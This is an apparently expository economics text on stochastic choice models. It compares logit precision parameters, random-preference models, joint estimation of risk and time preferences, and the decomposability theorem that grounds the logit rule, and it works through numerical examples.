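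The same difficulty affects comparisons between people. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, give an example with a lottery that pays 80 or 20 with equal probability. They use the utility function m^α, where α below one means risk aversion, and start with λ = 1 for everyone. A person with α = 0.8 values the lottery the same as a sure 48, and chooses it over a sure 46 with probability 68%. A risk-seeking person with α = 1.2 values it the same as a sure 52, and chooses it over a sure 50 with probability 99%. Each gives up two units of money by choosing the sure amount. To make the second person as error-prone as the first, λ must fall from 1 to 0.15.

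### Choosing $11 over $10

With λ = 0.1 per dollar, the additive logit rule predicts that a person takes $11 over $10 only 52.5% of the time, even though the choice is easy. Raising this to 99% requires a λ of about 4.6 per dollar. But the delayed $15, the 80% chance of $15 and the ambiguous bet from the first section are each worth $12 to the person, so the same increase in λ raises the probability of choosing any of them over a sure $10 from 55.0% to 99.99%.

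People are much less consistent than that when they choose between lotteries. According to Olschewski and colleagues, people who face the same two lotteries twice make the same choice about 75% to 85% of the time. A repeat rate of 80% corresponds to choosing the favoured lottery with probability 89%, or log-odds of 2.1. If λ were 4.6 per dollar, the two lotteries would have to differ in value by only about 45 cents to produce those odds. Many experiments use prizes of up to 100 units, so few of their pairs are likely to be that close. A model with one fixed λ therefore can't predict both reliable choices between $11 and $10 and the inconsistency people show with lotteries.

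A tremble doesn't solve this. A tremble of τ changes a choice probability of p to (1 − τ)p + τ(1 − p), which is always closer to 50%. Adding a tremble to the logit rule with λ = 0.1 therefore makes the choice of $11 even less reliable. With λ = 4.6 and a tremble of 11%, the person repeats about 80% of choices between lotteries, but also takes $10 over $11 about 12% of the time.

Trembles are more useful in random parameter models, which otherwise predict that people never make mistakes about sure sums. In such a model, the probability of choosing $10 today over $20 today equals the tremble. Because time and risk tasks share these options, the tremble should be the same whichever type of task the analyst uses to estimate it.

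Another repair makes the noise depend on the options, as in Wilcox's contextual utility model, which divides the difference in utility between the options by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes. When both options are sure sums, these differences are equal, so the log-odds of choosing the larger sum are λ. With a λ of 4.6, someone chooses $11 over $10 with probability 99%, while someone with ω = 0.5 still chooses the gamble from the risk section over the sure $5 with probability 41%. The drawback is that the probability of choosing the larger of two sure sums is always 99%, whether the alternative to $10 is $10.01 or $10,000.

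Applied researchers have used this correction only in risk tasks. Apesteguia and colleagues note that studies estimating risk and time preferences together set the divisor to one in the time tasks. This breaks the shared-options requirement, because the log-odds of $20 against $10 today are λ_R in the risk part of the model and λ_T[u(20) − u(10)] in the time part. The two can be equal for one pair of sums but not for all pairs. To meet the requirement, a correction for noise has to apply in every domain, or at least give the same log-odds across domains for sure, immediate sums.

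He and Natenzon (2024) offer a more general way to let noise vary. In their model, each observable attribute contributes to the vertical and horizontal differentiation between options. Economists usually call a difference vertical if everyone agrees which option is better and horizontal if the answer depends on taste. A choice between $11 and $10 today involves only a vertical difference, whereas a choice between $11 next month and $10 today also involves a horizontal one, because people differ in patience. A model that associates mistakes mainly with horizontal differences could make the first choice nearly certain and leave the second random. He and Natenzon prove that choices between pairs of options are enough to identify both components and all the other parameters. The log-odds in such a model no longer depend only on the difference in value, so the model is less simple than the logit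 rule.

### Multiplying both values by the same factor

A single λ also has consequences for options that are not shared. Suppose a delay, a low probability of payment or doubt about an event reduces the values of two rewards by the same factor k. The additive logit rule then gives

log-odds of x against y = λ × k × [u(x) − u(y)].

For two rewards that arrive on the same date, k is the discount factor D(t). If each prize comes with probability p and the person otherwise gets nothing, k is p, because the utility of getting nothing cancels out of the difference. For two bets on the same event, k is the event's subjective probability or, under maxmin expected utility, the lowest probability the person considers possible.

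The table applies this to $20 and $10, with linear utility, λ = 0.1 for the additive rule, and λ = 1 for the ratio rule.

| Common factor | Delay to both rewards if δ = 0.8 per year | Probability of receiving either prize | $20 chosen, additive logit | $20 chosen, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.1 years | 50% | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 10.3 years | 10% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
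| 0.01 | 20.6 years | 1% | 50.2% | 66.7% |

When a common factor of 0.1 multiplies both amounts, the additive rule makes the choice between $20 and $10 as close to even as the choice between $11 and $10 today. The same property makes the discounted logit violate weak stationarity.

The smooth model of ambiguity is an exception. It applies the function φ to each expected utility before averaging, so a common factor multiplies the final value only if φ is a power function.

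If one λ and one utility function apply throughout, the additive rule predicts that, with a discount factor of 0.8 per year, delaying both payments by 3.1 years weakens the preference for $20 over $10 by exactly as much as giving both a 50% chance of being paid. None of the separate models makes this prediction. The rule also provides a second way to measure patience. If the log-odds of choosing $20 over $10 fall from 1 to 0.8 when both payments are a year away, the discount factor must be 0.8. The person should then be indifferent between $10 today and $12.50 in a year. If their choices between earlier and later payments imply a different discount factor, the model is wrong.

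Experiments usually pay for one randomly chosen question, which makes the size of λ hard to interpret. Lu and Saito (2018), in *Random Intertemporal Choice*, point out that a person who maximises expected utility treats each question as if it were the only one. This no longer holds with an additive error, because the chance that a question counts scales the utility differences but not the error. If each of 100 questions is equally likely to count and people take this into account, utility differences are multiplied by 0.01, and a λ of 0.1 per dollar in the experiment would correspond to a λ of 10 per dollar for a choice that is certain to count. People probably don't scale down the stakes this much, but a λ from an experiment that pays for every answer may not be comparable with one from an experiment that pays for a single answer.

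### Noise that looks like a common ratio effect

The additive rule can lead analysts to see a non-standard preference where there is none. Suppose a person with linear utility and λ = 0.5 per dollar chooses between a sure $10 and a 40% chance of $20, which has an expected value of $8. The log-odds of choosing the safer option are 1, so the person takes it 73.1% of the time. Dividing both winning probabilities by four changes the choice to a 25% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $20. The log-odds fall to 0.25, and the person takes the safer option 56.2% of the time.

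If 1,000 such people answer each question once, about 320 will choose the safer option in the first question and the riskier one in the second, and about 151 will do the opposite. Experimenters have often taken an imbalance in this direction as evidence for the common ratio effect and against expected utility, assuming that random mistakes would produce equal numbers of both switches. Here everyone maximises expected utility with noise, and the imbalance appears because people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

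The effect is similar under ambiguity. Under maxmin, an ambiguity-averse person who chooses a known urn over an unknown one 73.1% of the time will do so only 52.5% of the time if there is a 10% chance that the choice counts. An analyst might conclude that the person's ambiguity aversion fades at low probabilities.

If the majority switches to the riskier option, another explanation is still needed, but if the shift is smaller, λ should be estimated again using only the low-probability questions. If the additive rule is right, this estimate should match the one from the other questions. If people are just as decisive at low probabilities, the estimate will rise in inverse proportion to the common factor.

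### Ratio rules and random preferences

A ratio rule avoids the shrinking log-odds because any factor common to the two values cancels out of their ratio. Under this rule, for choice probabilities between sure sums to be the same in every domain, λ × ln(u) must be the same in each domain up to a constant.

This works only if getting nothing has a utility of exactly zero. Suppose an analyst adds 10 to every utility, which changes nothing in ordinary expected utility theory. With λ = 1, a person then chooses a certain $20 over a certain $10 with probability 30/50, or 60%. If each prize has only a 10% chance, the expected utilities are 12 and 11, and the probability falls to 52.2%, so the common factor of 10% affects the choice again. This problem arises in practice when analysts add a person's normal daily income to each prize before calculating its utility, because winning nothing then has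 a nonzero utility.

Ratio rules don't solve the problem with $11 and $10 either. The probability of taking the $11 is 52.4% when λ is 1, and reaching 99% requires a λ of about 48. Any two options whose values differ by 10% would then be as easy to tell apart as $11 and $10, however complicated the options were.

Random-preference models cancel the common factor in a different way. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, assume that a utility function is drawn at random for each choice and that the person takes the lottery with the highest expected utility under that function. If x has higher expected utility than y under the function drawn, then a 10% chance of x also has higher expected utility than a 10% chance of y. The common factor changes the size of the difference in expected utility but not its sign, and only the sign determines the choice in this model.

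In the random parameter example from the first section, a person whose ω is centred on 0.5 chooses the sure $5 over the gamble on $60 with probability 82.5%. This probability stays the same if the choice has only a 10% chance of being carried out and the person gets $1 otherwise, whereas the logit probability in the risk section fell to 52.8%.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that choices fit their model exactly when they satisfy four conditions. Linearity, the condition that cancels the common factor, requires that mixing every lottery in a menu with the same other lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Monotonicity, which here is unrelated to risk aversion, requires that adding lotteries to a menu never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the choice probabilities. Extremeness requires that people never choose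 a lottery that is a mixture of other lotteries in the menu. For example, if a menu contains the sure $5, the gamble and a coin toss between the two, nobody chooses the coin toss.

Extremeness seems too strong for someone who finds the decision difficult and would be happy to let the coin decide. Like other random parameter models, the model also rules out obvious mistakes. It allows no common ratio effect, so even the fall from 73.1% to 56.2% in the earlier example would contradict it, though a logit model explains that fall with ordinary noise.

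Lu and Saito apply the same idea to delayed payments. They keep the utility function fixed and make the discount function random. Suppose a person's annual discount factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and utility is linear. The person prefers $15 in a year to $10 now whenever the discount factor is above two thirds, which happens 83.3% of the time. Delaying both payments by another five years changes neither the switching point nor the probability. In the discounted logit with a fixed discount factor of 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the same delay lowers the probability of choosing the $15 from 55.0% to 51.6%.

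Lu and Saito call this invariance stochastic stationarity. Random geometric discounting implies stochastic stationarity, but the converse is false. In their counterexample, some people discount more between today and the first period, and others discount more between the first and second periods. Delaying everything by one period makes each type choose as the other did, so the overall choice frequencies stay the same even though individuals reverse their choices. To characterise random geometric discounting, they need a further condition ensuring that the proportion of value lost per period never increases with delay.

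A two-year field study by Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger, in which individual discount factors changed but their overall distribution did not, is cited as evidence for stochastic stationarity. This result is more relevant to whether a population's choices are stable from one year to the next than to whether people choose differently when both payments are further away.

A drawback of random discounting is a condition called initial determinism, under which choices cannot be random if the options differ only in what they pay today. Pennesi contrasts this with the discounted Luce rule, which allows random choice even when nothing is delayed. In Lu and Saito's basic model, a person must always make the same choice between two immediate lotteries, so the model covers time but cannot explain random choice when only risk is involved.

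Lu and Saito's extension makes utility random too, so choices between immediate lotteries can vary. They prove that choices between pairs of consumption streams are enough to recover the joint distribution of utility and discounting. But if every utility function increases with money, people in the model still never choose $10 over $20. Lu's random sets of beliefs have the same advantage and limitation for ambiguous bets.

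### Estimating risk and time preferences together

The shared-options requirement has a practical use even for someone who cares only about patience. People discount the utility of money rather than money itself, and lotteries provide information about the curvature of utility. With CRRA utility and little other income, a person who is indifferent between an earlier and a later sum has a continuous discount rate of

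(1 − ω) × ln(later sum / earlier sum) / years between them.

Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 today and $125 in a year. With linear utility, their discount rate is 22.3%. It is only 11.2% if ω is 0.5 and 5.6% if ω is 0.75, because the extra $25 then adds less utility.

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, used this idea to design their experiment with Danish adults. Each participant made four sets of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and six between an earlier and a later payment. The team estimated the curvature of utility and the discount rate together. Participants were generally risk-averse, and the estimated discount rates were significantly lower than in previous studies. Later estimates from the same experiment show the size of the effect. Apesteguia and Ballester's logit fit with linear utility gave an annual discount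 rate of 27%, while the joint model of Apesteguia and colleagues gave a mean of 12.5% for a slightly smaller sample.

Any error in the curvature carries over to the discount rate. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated the Danes' average risk aversion at 0.66 with a logit model and 0.75 with a random parameter model. For the person who is indifferent between $100 and $125, these estimates imply discount rates of 7.6% and 5.6%. Researchers who model noise in risky choice differently will therefore estimate different discount rates, even if they accept the same model of time.

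Andersen and colleagues jointly estimated one utility function for lotteries and delayed payments, using ratio rules with a separate noise parameter for each. Their model therefore gives two different probabilities of choosing 3,850 kroner today over 2,000 kroner today, depending on whether an analyst applies the lottery part or the delayed-payment part.

This is a sensible choice for measuring discount rates, because assuming the same noise in two tasks of different difficulty could distort the estimates of patience. It could even meet the shared-options requirement if the extra noise came from comparing dates and disappeared when both payments were immediate, but the noise parameter for the time tasks would then have to depend on the dates. *Discounting Behavior* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) again stresses the need to account for the curvature of utility, and adds that distinguishing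 between types of discounting requires several tasks and time horizons.

### One distribution for both tasks

The random discounted expected utility model of Apesteguia and colleagues uses a single source of randomness. Before each choice, the person draws a level of risk aversion ω and a discount rate from a joint distribution, then takes the option with the highest discounted expected utility. In the version they estimate, the distribution is bivariate normal, so the model has two means, two standard deviations and a correlation, but no λ.

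Suppose a person choosing between the sure $5 and the gamble on $60 takes the gamble 30% of the time when the chance of winning is 0.1, and 80% of the time when it is 0.3. The switching point is ω = 0.19 in the first case and ω = 0.80 in the second. A normal distribution with 30% of its draws below 0.19 and 80% below 0.80 has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.45.

These risky choices already imply some randomness in choices over time. Suppose the discount rate is always 15% and the person has little other income. By the formula above, the person prefers $15 in a year to $10 now if (1 − ω) × 0.405 exceeds 0.15, which requires ω to be below 0.63. This happens in 68% of draws, so the person chooses the later payment 68% of the time, even without noise specific to the time task. Adding the same delay to both payments doesn't change this probability.

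Apesteguia and colleagues prove that shifts in the distribution change the model's predictions in sensible ways. Higher discount rates make people choose earlier payments more often and do not affect choices between immediate lotteries. Higher risk aversion makes people choose safer lotteries and earlier payments, since greater curvature reduces the benefit of the larger sum. Two suitable risk questions and three suitable time questions are enough to identify all five parameters if the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly.

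They estimated the model on 202 of the 253 Danish participants, excluding those who reported indifference or never switched between options in one of the two domains. They removed the questions in which one option was plainly better, because the model gives zero probability to choosing the worse option. The estimated mean of ω was 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.90. For comparison, they fitted a ratio rule like that of Andersen and colleagues and a version of contextual utility, each with separate noise parameters for risk and time. All three models gave similar average risk aversion and discount rates for the whole sample. The random-preference model fitted slightly better, but it had one more parameter.

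The differences were much larger for individual participants. In both alternative models the average ω across individuals was negative, which would mean that the typical Dane sought risk. Its standard deviation was about ten times that for the whole population. The implausible estimates mostly belonged to people who never switched in at least one set of questions. There were 99 such people in the risk tasks and 90 in the time tasks, too many to dismiss as outliers.

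With the ratio rule, an error in estimating risk aversion can also distort the estimated discount rate. The rule could not produce estimates of ω much above one, where CRRA utilities become negative, although about a third of the participants appeared to be more risk-averse than that. When such a person chose many later payments, the model underestimated their risk aversion and compensated by overestimating their discount rate.

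The random-preference model does well partly because of the benchmark. Apesteguia and colleagues judged the individual estimates by comparing them with simple estimates based on where each participant switched. These simple estimates use the same switching points as the random-preference model, so a close match is not surprising. The implausible values in the other models are better evidence, because we can see that they are implausible without the benchmark.

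The strong negative correlation between risk aversion and discount rates doesn't show that cautious people are naturally more patient, because at least some of it comes from how the rates were calculated. The correlation was −0.76 in the simple estimates and −0.96 in the random-preference model. Apesteguia and colleagues calculated each simple discount rate from a level of risk aversion, and for the same time choice a higher ω always implies a lower rate.

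Their second data set tests the common-factor prediction directly. In an experiment by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, 80 people answered 84 questions, each asking them to divide 100 tokens between an earlier and a later payment. Each payment had its own probability of being made. The random-preference model predicts that the division depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so halving both should not change people's choices, but it did. The model is too rigid here. The additive rule is also too rigid, but in the opposite direction, because it predicts exactly how fast preferences must weaken.

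The model still reproduced the overall pattern of choices in this experiment better than an additive logit. About 48% of the allocations put everything on one date, and the additive model could account for these only with a convex utility function, which implies risk seeking. But Apesteguia and colleagues gave that model no free precision parameter, so its utility function had to determine both the person's preferences and the accuracy of the choices. This may partly explain the convex estimate. The average ω in the random-preference model was 0.21, far below the Danish estimate of 0.78, so even a model with one source of randomness does not guarantee the same estimated preferences across different kinds of tasks.

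### Estimates of precision that depend on preferences

More data doesn't necessarily make λ comparable across domains, because a change in the estimate of λ can offset a change in the estimated preferences. Olschewski and colleagues give an example with two people and two pairs of lotteries. One person is risk-averse, with α = 0.8 and λ = 0.12, and the other is risk-seeking, with α = 1.2 and λ = 0.0188. Both choose one lottery with probability 74% in the first pair and 63% in the second. Only a huge number of answers to these questions could distinguish the two people.

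To see how often this happens, Olschewski and colleagues simulated people who each made 60 choices, then estimated α and λ from those choices. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of several conditions. When the lotteries were random, the estimates of α and λ had a correlation of −0.68 and a rank correlation of −0.90. Every simulated person in a condition had the same true parameters, so the correlation came entirely from estimation error. A researcher who finds that less risk-averse people have lower precision may be seeing this error.

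Precision was also much harder to measure than risk attitude. With random lotteries, the estimate of λ was on average more than five times the true value, while the estimate of α was about 10% too high. When the lotteries were chosen so that people with different risk attitudes would prefer different ones, the average overestimate fell to about 40% for λ and less than 1% for α. Even then, the estimate of λ was typically off by 76% of the true value, compared with 12% for α. Sampling error could easily explain a twofold difference between a person's λ estimates from two tasks. Any study of whether precision correlates across tasks has to allow for this error.

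Rescaling utility removes most of the correlation between the two estimates. In one version, the analyst shifts and stretches the expected utilities of all the lotteries in an experiment so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This reduced the correlation to about −0.07 and the average overestimate of λ to around 16%. But the estimates of α became slightly less accurate for the better-designed sets of lotteries.

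This rescaling makes λ easier to compare between people who do the same task but harder to compare between tasks. Suppose utility is linear, and one task has options worth $0 to $20 while another has options worth $0 to $200. With a rescaled λ of 10 in both, a difference of one dollar changes the log-odds by 0.5 in the first task and 0.05 in the second. The log-odds of choosing a sure $20 over a sure $10 would then be 5 in the first task and 0.5 in the second, which violates the shared-options requirement.

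Olschewski and colleagues also consider a version that converts each lottery's expected utility back into money, as in logit on certainty equivalents. An analyst could do the same for delayed rewards and ambiguous bets by replacing every option with the sure, immediate sum that the person considers equally good. One λ per dollar would then apply to everything, and the three models would by construction give the same choice probabilities for options they share. But the method has the problems with CRRA utility and certainty equivalents described earlier, and common factors can have even larger effects. With ω = 0.5, halving the probability of both prizes divides their money equivalents by four. A 50% chance of $20 is worth $5 and a 50% chance of $10 is worth $2.50, so with λ = 0.1 the probability of choosing the $20 prize falls from 73.1% to 56.2%, compared with 62.2% in the table above.

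## Why consistency across separate decisions leads to the logit rule

A rideshare driver who accepts a trip in the morning will get other offers in the afternoon. An analyst who studies the morning choice usually leaves out the rest of the day, assuming that it makes no difference. This assumption limits which models the analyst can use. In *Decomposable Stochastic Choice* (2023), Fedor Sandomirskiy and Omer Tamuz proved that if people make separate decisions about money independently, and with the same probabilities as in isolation, then under two mild conditions they must follow the logit rule. The precision parameter λ must also be the same in every decision, which is a reason to use a single value for all of them.

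### Two decisions in one menu

In this framework, a menu consists of actions and the amount of money each one pays. The names of the actions are only labels. Suppose a test has two questions, and each pays $1 for the right answer and nothing for the wrong one. Together the questions form a menu of four actions: getting both right pays $2, getting only the first or only the second right pays $1, and getting both wrong pays nothing. This is a product menu, because each action pays the sum of what its two answers pay separately. If the experimenter paid $1 only for two right answers, the actions would be the same but the menu would not be a product menu, since the value of getting the first question right would depend on the answer to the second.

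Decomposability requires that choices in a product menu be independent and that each have the same probabilities as when it is made alone. For example, someone who gets each of two questions right two thirds of the time when they are asked separately must, when they are asked together, get both right 4/9 of the time, only the first 2/9, only the second 2/9, and neither 1/9. The condition does not restrict behaviour in the all-or-nothing test.

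Neutrality requires that two actions in the same menu be chosen with the same probability if they have the same outcome. A habit of picking whichever option comes first would violate it.

Continuity requires that small changes in the amounts cause only small changes in the probabilities. If someone always takes the larger sum and tosses a coin between equal sums, their choices satisfy decomposability and neutrality but not continuity. This person takes each of two $10 payments half the time, but an extra cent on one of them raises its probability to 100%.

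The theorem is that a rule satisfies all three conditions exactly when there is a number λ such that, in every menu,

P(a | A) = exp(λ × o(a)) / Σ exp(λ × o(b)),

where o(a) is the money that action a pays. Neutrality alone would allow a negative λ, which describes a person who prefers less money. Sandomirskiy and colleagues exclude this in 2026 by replacing neutrality with a stronger condition, under which an action that pays more is at least as likely as one that pays less. They call it monotonicity, but it has nothing to do with aversion parameters.

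Each condition is weak on its own. Decomposability, for example, allows any behaviour in menus that are not product menus. But together the three conditions determine the probabilities in those menus too, including those in the all-or-nothing test.

The formula contains dollars where earlier models had utility, so the theorem rules out curved utility as well as other kinds of noise. Suppose a person choosing between $20 and $10 also receives a sure $100, which is the simplest kind of separate decision because it has only one option. The choice is now between $120 and $110, and decomposability requires the same probabilities as without the $100. If utility is the square root of dollars and λ = 1, adding the $100 lowers the probability of taking the larger sum from 78.7% to 61.5%. Under the ratio rule, the probability falls from 66.7% to 52.2%. Decomposability therefore requires people to ignore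 money they will get anyway, which is plausible for small sums but much less so for sums that would change how they live.

### The proof, with 59 small choices

Sandomirskiy and colleagues explain the argument using a menu whose three actions pay −$17, −$17 and $42. Neutrality makes the two losing actions equally likely. To compare a losing action with the winning one, they add 59 separate choices between $0 and $1. A person who picks the $42 and then takes $0 every time ends up with $42. So does a person who picks a particular −$17 action and then takes $1 every time, because −17 + 59 = 42. By neutrality these two combined actions are equally likely, and decomposability lets us write each probability as a product:

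P($42) × P($0)^59 = P(−$17) × P($1)^59.

The odds of choosing $42 over −$17 are therefore the odds of choosing $1 over $0, raised to the power 59. If λ is the log-odds of choosing $1 over $0, the log-odds of choosing $42 over −$17 are 59λ, as in the logit rule. Someone who chooses $1 over $0 only 52.5% of the time has a λ of about 0.1, and so must choose $42 over −$17 about 99.7% of the time.

The same method works for any menu of whole-dollar amounts. A choice between nothing and one cent extends it to amounts in cents, smaller units extend it to all fractional amounts, and continuity covers the remaining amounts.

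The result can be derived from menus of only eight actions, although the combined menu in this example has 3 × 2^59, about 1.7 billion billion, which is more than anyone could ever face. One such smaller menu combines three separate choices: $0 or x, $0 or y, and $0 or x + y. Taking the first two sums and declining the third pays as much as declining the first two and taking the third. Setting the probabilities of these two actions equal shows that the log-odds of taking x + y must be the sum of the log-odds of taking x and of taking y. If the log-odds are 0.1 for $1, they must be 0.2 for $2 and 0.3 for $3. If the log-odds are also continuous in the amount, they must be proportional to it.

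### How much one choice rate reveals

Suppose a menu offers $0, $2 and $7, and an analyst knows only that a person chooses $0 with probability 5%. If the person is at least as likely to choose a larger sum as a smaller one, the probability of choosing $7 could be anything from 47.5% to 90%. This is not a product menu, so decomposability seems to have no bearing on it.

The theorem, however, implies that the person follows the logit rule, so λ must satisfy 1/(1 + e^(2λ) + e^(7λ)) = 0.05. The solution is about 0.403 per dollar, which gives a probability of 11.2% for the $2 and 83.8% for the $7. This value of λ also determines the person's behaviour in every other menu. For example, they must choose $1 over $0 with probability 59.9%. A single well-measured choice rate from another menu could therefore refute the rule.

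### Why probit fails

Replacing logit's Gumbel shocks with probit's normal ones seems like a small change, and the two models are hard to tell apart in a single choice between two options. If each shock has a standard deviation of 1, a person gets a $1 question right 76% of the time.

If the test has two such questions, an analyst can add a separate shock to each of the four combined actions. Probit then gives probabilities of 61.7% for getting both right, 17.5% for only the first, 17.5% for only the second, and 3.3% for neither. The probability of getting the first question right is now 61.7% + 17.5% = 79.2%, which is higher than when it is the only question, although neither question affects the other. With Gumbel shocks of the usual size, the probability is 73.1% whether the test has one question or two.

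Sandomirskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the thin tails of the normal distribution. Getting both questions wrong pays $2 less than getting both right, and normal shocks are rarely large enough to offset that difference. The person therefore gets both wrong only 3.3% of the time, compared with almost 6% if the two choices were independent.

The analyst could instead give each question its own shocks and multiply the probabilities. This model satisfies decomposability by construction but violates monotonicity. In one example, a person chooses separately between $0 and $9, $0 and $6, and $0 and $6. Under this model, the person is more likely to take only the $9 than to take only the two $6 payments, even though those total $12.

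Both combinations have a probability of about one in ten billion, but smaller sums produce the same reversal at rates that an experiment could detect. With payments of $3, $1.60 and $1.60, the person takes only the $3 payment 1.6% of the time and only the two smaller ones 1.3% of the time, although the smaller ones total $3.20. The log-odds of taking a payment rise more than in proportion to its amount, from 1.91 for $1.60 to 4.06 for $3, so declining the $3 payment is a rarer mistake than declining both $1.60 payments.

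Gumbel shocks are the only independent shocks that satisfy both decomposability and neutrality. With any other distribution, the model violates decomposability if the analyst adds the shocks to combined actions, and neutrality if the analyst adds them to the separate decisions.

### Allowing separate choices to be correlated

Decomposability is too strong if people have good and bad days, because someone who gets the first question right is probably more alert than usual and so more likely to get the second right too. Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore replace decomposability with independence of irrelevant decisions (IID), which requires only that each choice have the same probabilities in a product menu as in isolation.

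For a person who gets each of two questions right two thirds of the time, IID allows a probability of 1/2 for getting both right and 1/6 for each of the other three results. The choices are correlated, but the person still gets each question right with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. IID does not allow probabilities of 3/8 for both, 1/4 for only the first, 1/4 for only the second and 1/8 for neither, because the person would then get each question right with probability only 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8.

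Their theorem is that monotonicity, continuity and IID together imply random coefficients logit:

P(a | A) = average over λ of exp(λ × o(a)) / Σ exp(λ × o(b)).

The λ in this formula is random, and its distribution is the same for every menu. *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) called the same family mixed logit. The 2026 version uses that name only for mixtures with any utility functions, including curved ones.

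If each member of a population follows the logit rule with their own λ, the pooled choices always satisfy IID but generally violate decomposability. IID is therefore a more suitable assumption for an analyst who sees only how many people choose each option.

The proof relies on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti about random sequences in which order doesn't matter. Suppose a person faces infinitely many copies of every menu with whole-dollar amounts. IID ensures that the probabilities for the first hundred choices agree with those for the first thousand. Swapping the answers to two copies of the same menu leaves the total payoff unchanged, so by neutrality it also leaves the probability unchanged. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the choices behave as if the person first drew a set of choice probabilities at random and then used it to make every choice independently. Sandomirskiy and colleagues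 show that, with probability one, neutrality holds for the draw itself and not only on average. Given the draw, the choices are therefore decomposable and neutral, which makes them logit with some λ, and averaging over the draws gives random coefficients logit.

The weaker condition still makes sharp predictions. In the menu with $0, $2 and $7, a 5% probability of choosing the $0 no longer fixes the probability of choosing the $7, but that probability must be at least 83.8%. It can approach 90% if the person chooses at random 15% of the time and almost never makes a mistake otherwise.

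An analyst can also recover the whole distribution of λ from choice probabilities. If a menu has one action that pays $100 and about 22,000 that pay nothing, a person with λ = 0.2 per dollar almost always chooses the $100, while a person with λ = 0.05 does so less than 1% of the time. The share of choices that go to the $100 therefore approximates the probability that λ is above 0.1. Changing the number of actions that pay nothing gives other points on the distribution, although real experiments would need a more practical method.

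### What a random λ means for one person

When outcomes are sums of money, a random λ describes how well a person is choosing at the moment. Suppose someone is distracted half the time, with λ = 0, and alert half the time, with λ = 2 per dollar. They get a $1 question right 69.0% of the time. On a test with two such questions, they get both right 51.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% if the choices were independent.

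Mistakes in separate decisions can't be negatively correlated under this rule. A higher λ raises the average payoff from both choices, so good decisions tend to occur together. If λ is the same every time, the correlation is zero. Ruling out negative correlation is a substantial restriction on behaviour, and IID alone doesn't imply it. For example, a person who can concentrate on only one of two questions, and picks a different one each time, would tend to get one right and the other wrong.

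λ must also be drawn only once for the whole product menu. Suppose instead that a person is distracted or alert independently on each question of a test with questions worth $1, $1 and $2. The probability that they get only the two $1 questions right is 12.3%, and the probability that they get only the $2 question right is 7.1%. Both results pay $2, so neutrality requires these probabilities to be equal.

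Systematic changes in λ cause a similar problem. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, researchers estimate λ separately for the early, middle and late phases of an experiment to detect learning, which raises it, and fatigue, which lowers it. If λ is 1 per dollar for an early $1 question and 0.5 for a late one, the person gets only the early question right 27.6% of the time and only the late one right 16.7% of the time, even though both results pay the same amount. The rideshare example may have this problem, since a driver may well be more tired in the afternoon. The analyst could record money from early and late decisions as separate components of the outcome, but would then need a separate λ for each.

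When outcomes have several components, the coefficients measure more than noise. If a trip's outcome consists of its revenue, time, fuel and mileage, each has its own random coefficient. Dividing the coefficient on time by the coefficient on revenue gives the price the driver puts on an hour. Separate choices can now be negatively correlated, for example if drivers who care most about time care least about fuel. Payment streams, lotteries and acts can also serve as outcomes, once the analyst specifies how separate outcomes combine.

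### When people treat decisions almost separately

Sandomirskiy and Tamuz proved in 2023 that an approximately decomposable rule is close to logit, even if the labels of the actions have a small effect. People are unlikely to satisfy decomposability exactly, so the theorem would be of little practical use if small departures from it allowed completely different rules.

The three choices used in the proof show why the errors don't accumulate. Suppose that in every product of two menus, each joint probability is within about 1% of the product of the separate probabilities. The log-odds for x + y can then differ from the sum of those for x and y by at most about 0.04. Half the log-odds for $2 are therefore within 0.02 of the log-odds for $1, a quarter of those for $4 are within another 0.01, and so on, so the errors add up to no more than 0.04 however many times the amount doubles. This means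 the log-odds for any amount are within 0.04 of λ times that amount, a difference of about one percentage point in the choice probability when it is near 50%.

This argument requires the same small margin in every product menu, including very large ones, so a person who treats two decisions almost separately but is overwhelmed by ten does not count as approximately decomposable. For IID, Sandomirskiy and colleagues say only that they believe approximate versions of their conditions would lead to approximate random coefficients logit.

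### Other foundations of logit

Luce's derivation from IIA does not determine the value of each option. Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, argues that the standard ways of determining it assume most of what they are meant to derive. McFadden's derivation assumes that log-odds against a benchmark option equal a difference in utility. This amounts to assuming the logit rule for pairs, and IIA only extends it to larger menus. Assuming independent random shocks to utility also amounts to assuming logit, because only Gumbel shocks are compatible with IIA.

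Breitmoser instead adds three conditions to IIA. Adding the same constant to every utility must not change the choice probabilities, and the odds between two options must not depend on how the options are labelled or on the utility of a third option. Raising two options' utilities by the same amount must then multiply their choice weights by the same factor. Only an exponential function of utility has this property, which gives the logit rule with a single λ.

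Decomposability yields conditions similar to Breitmoser's from a different starting point. Adding a decision with only one option is equivalent to adding a constant to every outcome, and neutrality removes the effect of labels. IIA is derived instead of assumed. The main difference is that Breitmoser's conditions concern utilities, which an analyst cannot observe, while decomposability concerns sums of money. Decomposability is therefore easier to test directly, but it forces utility to be linear in money, whereas Breitmoser's theorem allows any utility function.

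Breitmoser reads the experimental evidence as compatible with IIA and with the condition that adding a constant to utilities leaves choice probabilities unchanged, but not with the other two conditions. He finds that people respond to labels and order, and that their errors grow with the range of possible outcomes. He therefore prefers Wilcox's contextual logit, which divides utility differences by that range. Dividing by the range conflicts with separate treatment. If the range is the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the menu and λ = 2, a person takes $10 over $0 88.1% of the time. When a separate choice between $100 and $0 is added, the combined outcomes run from $0 to $110, and the probability of taking the $10 falls to 54.5%.

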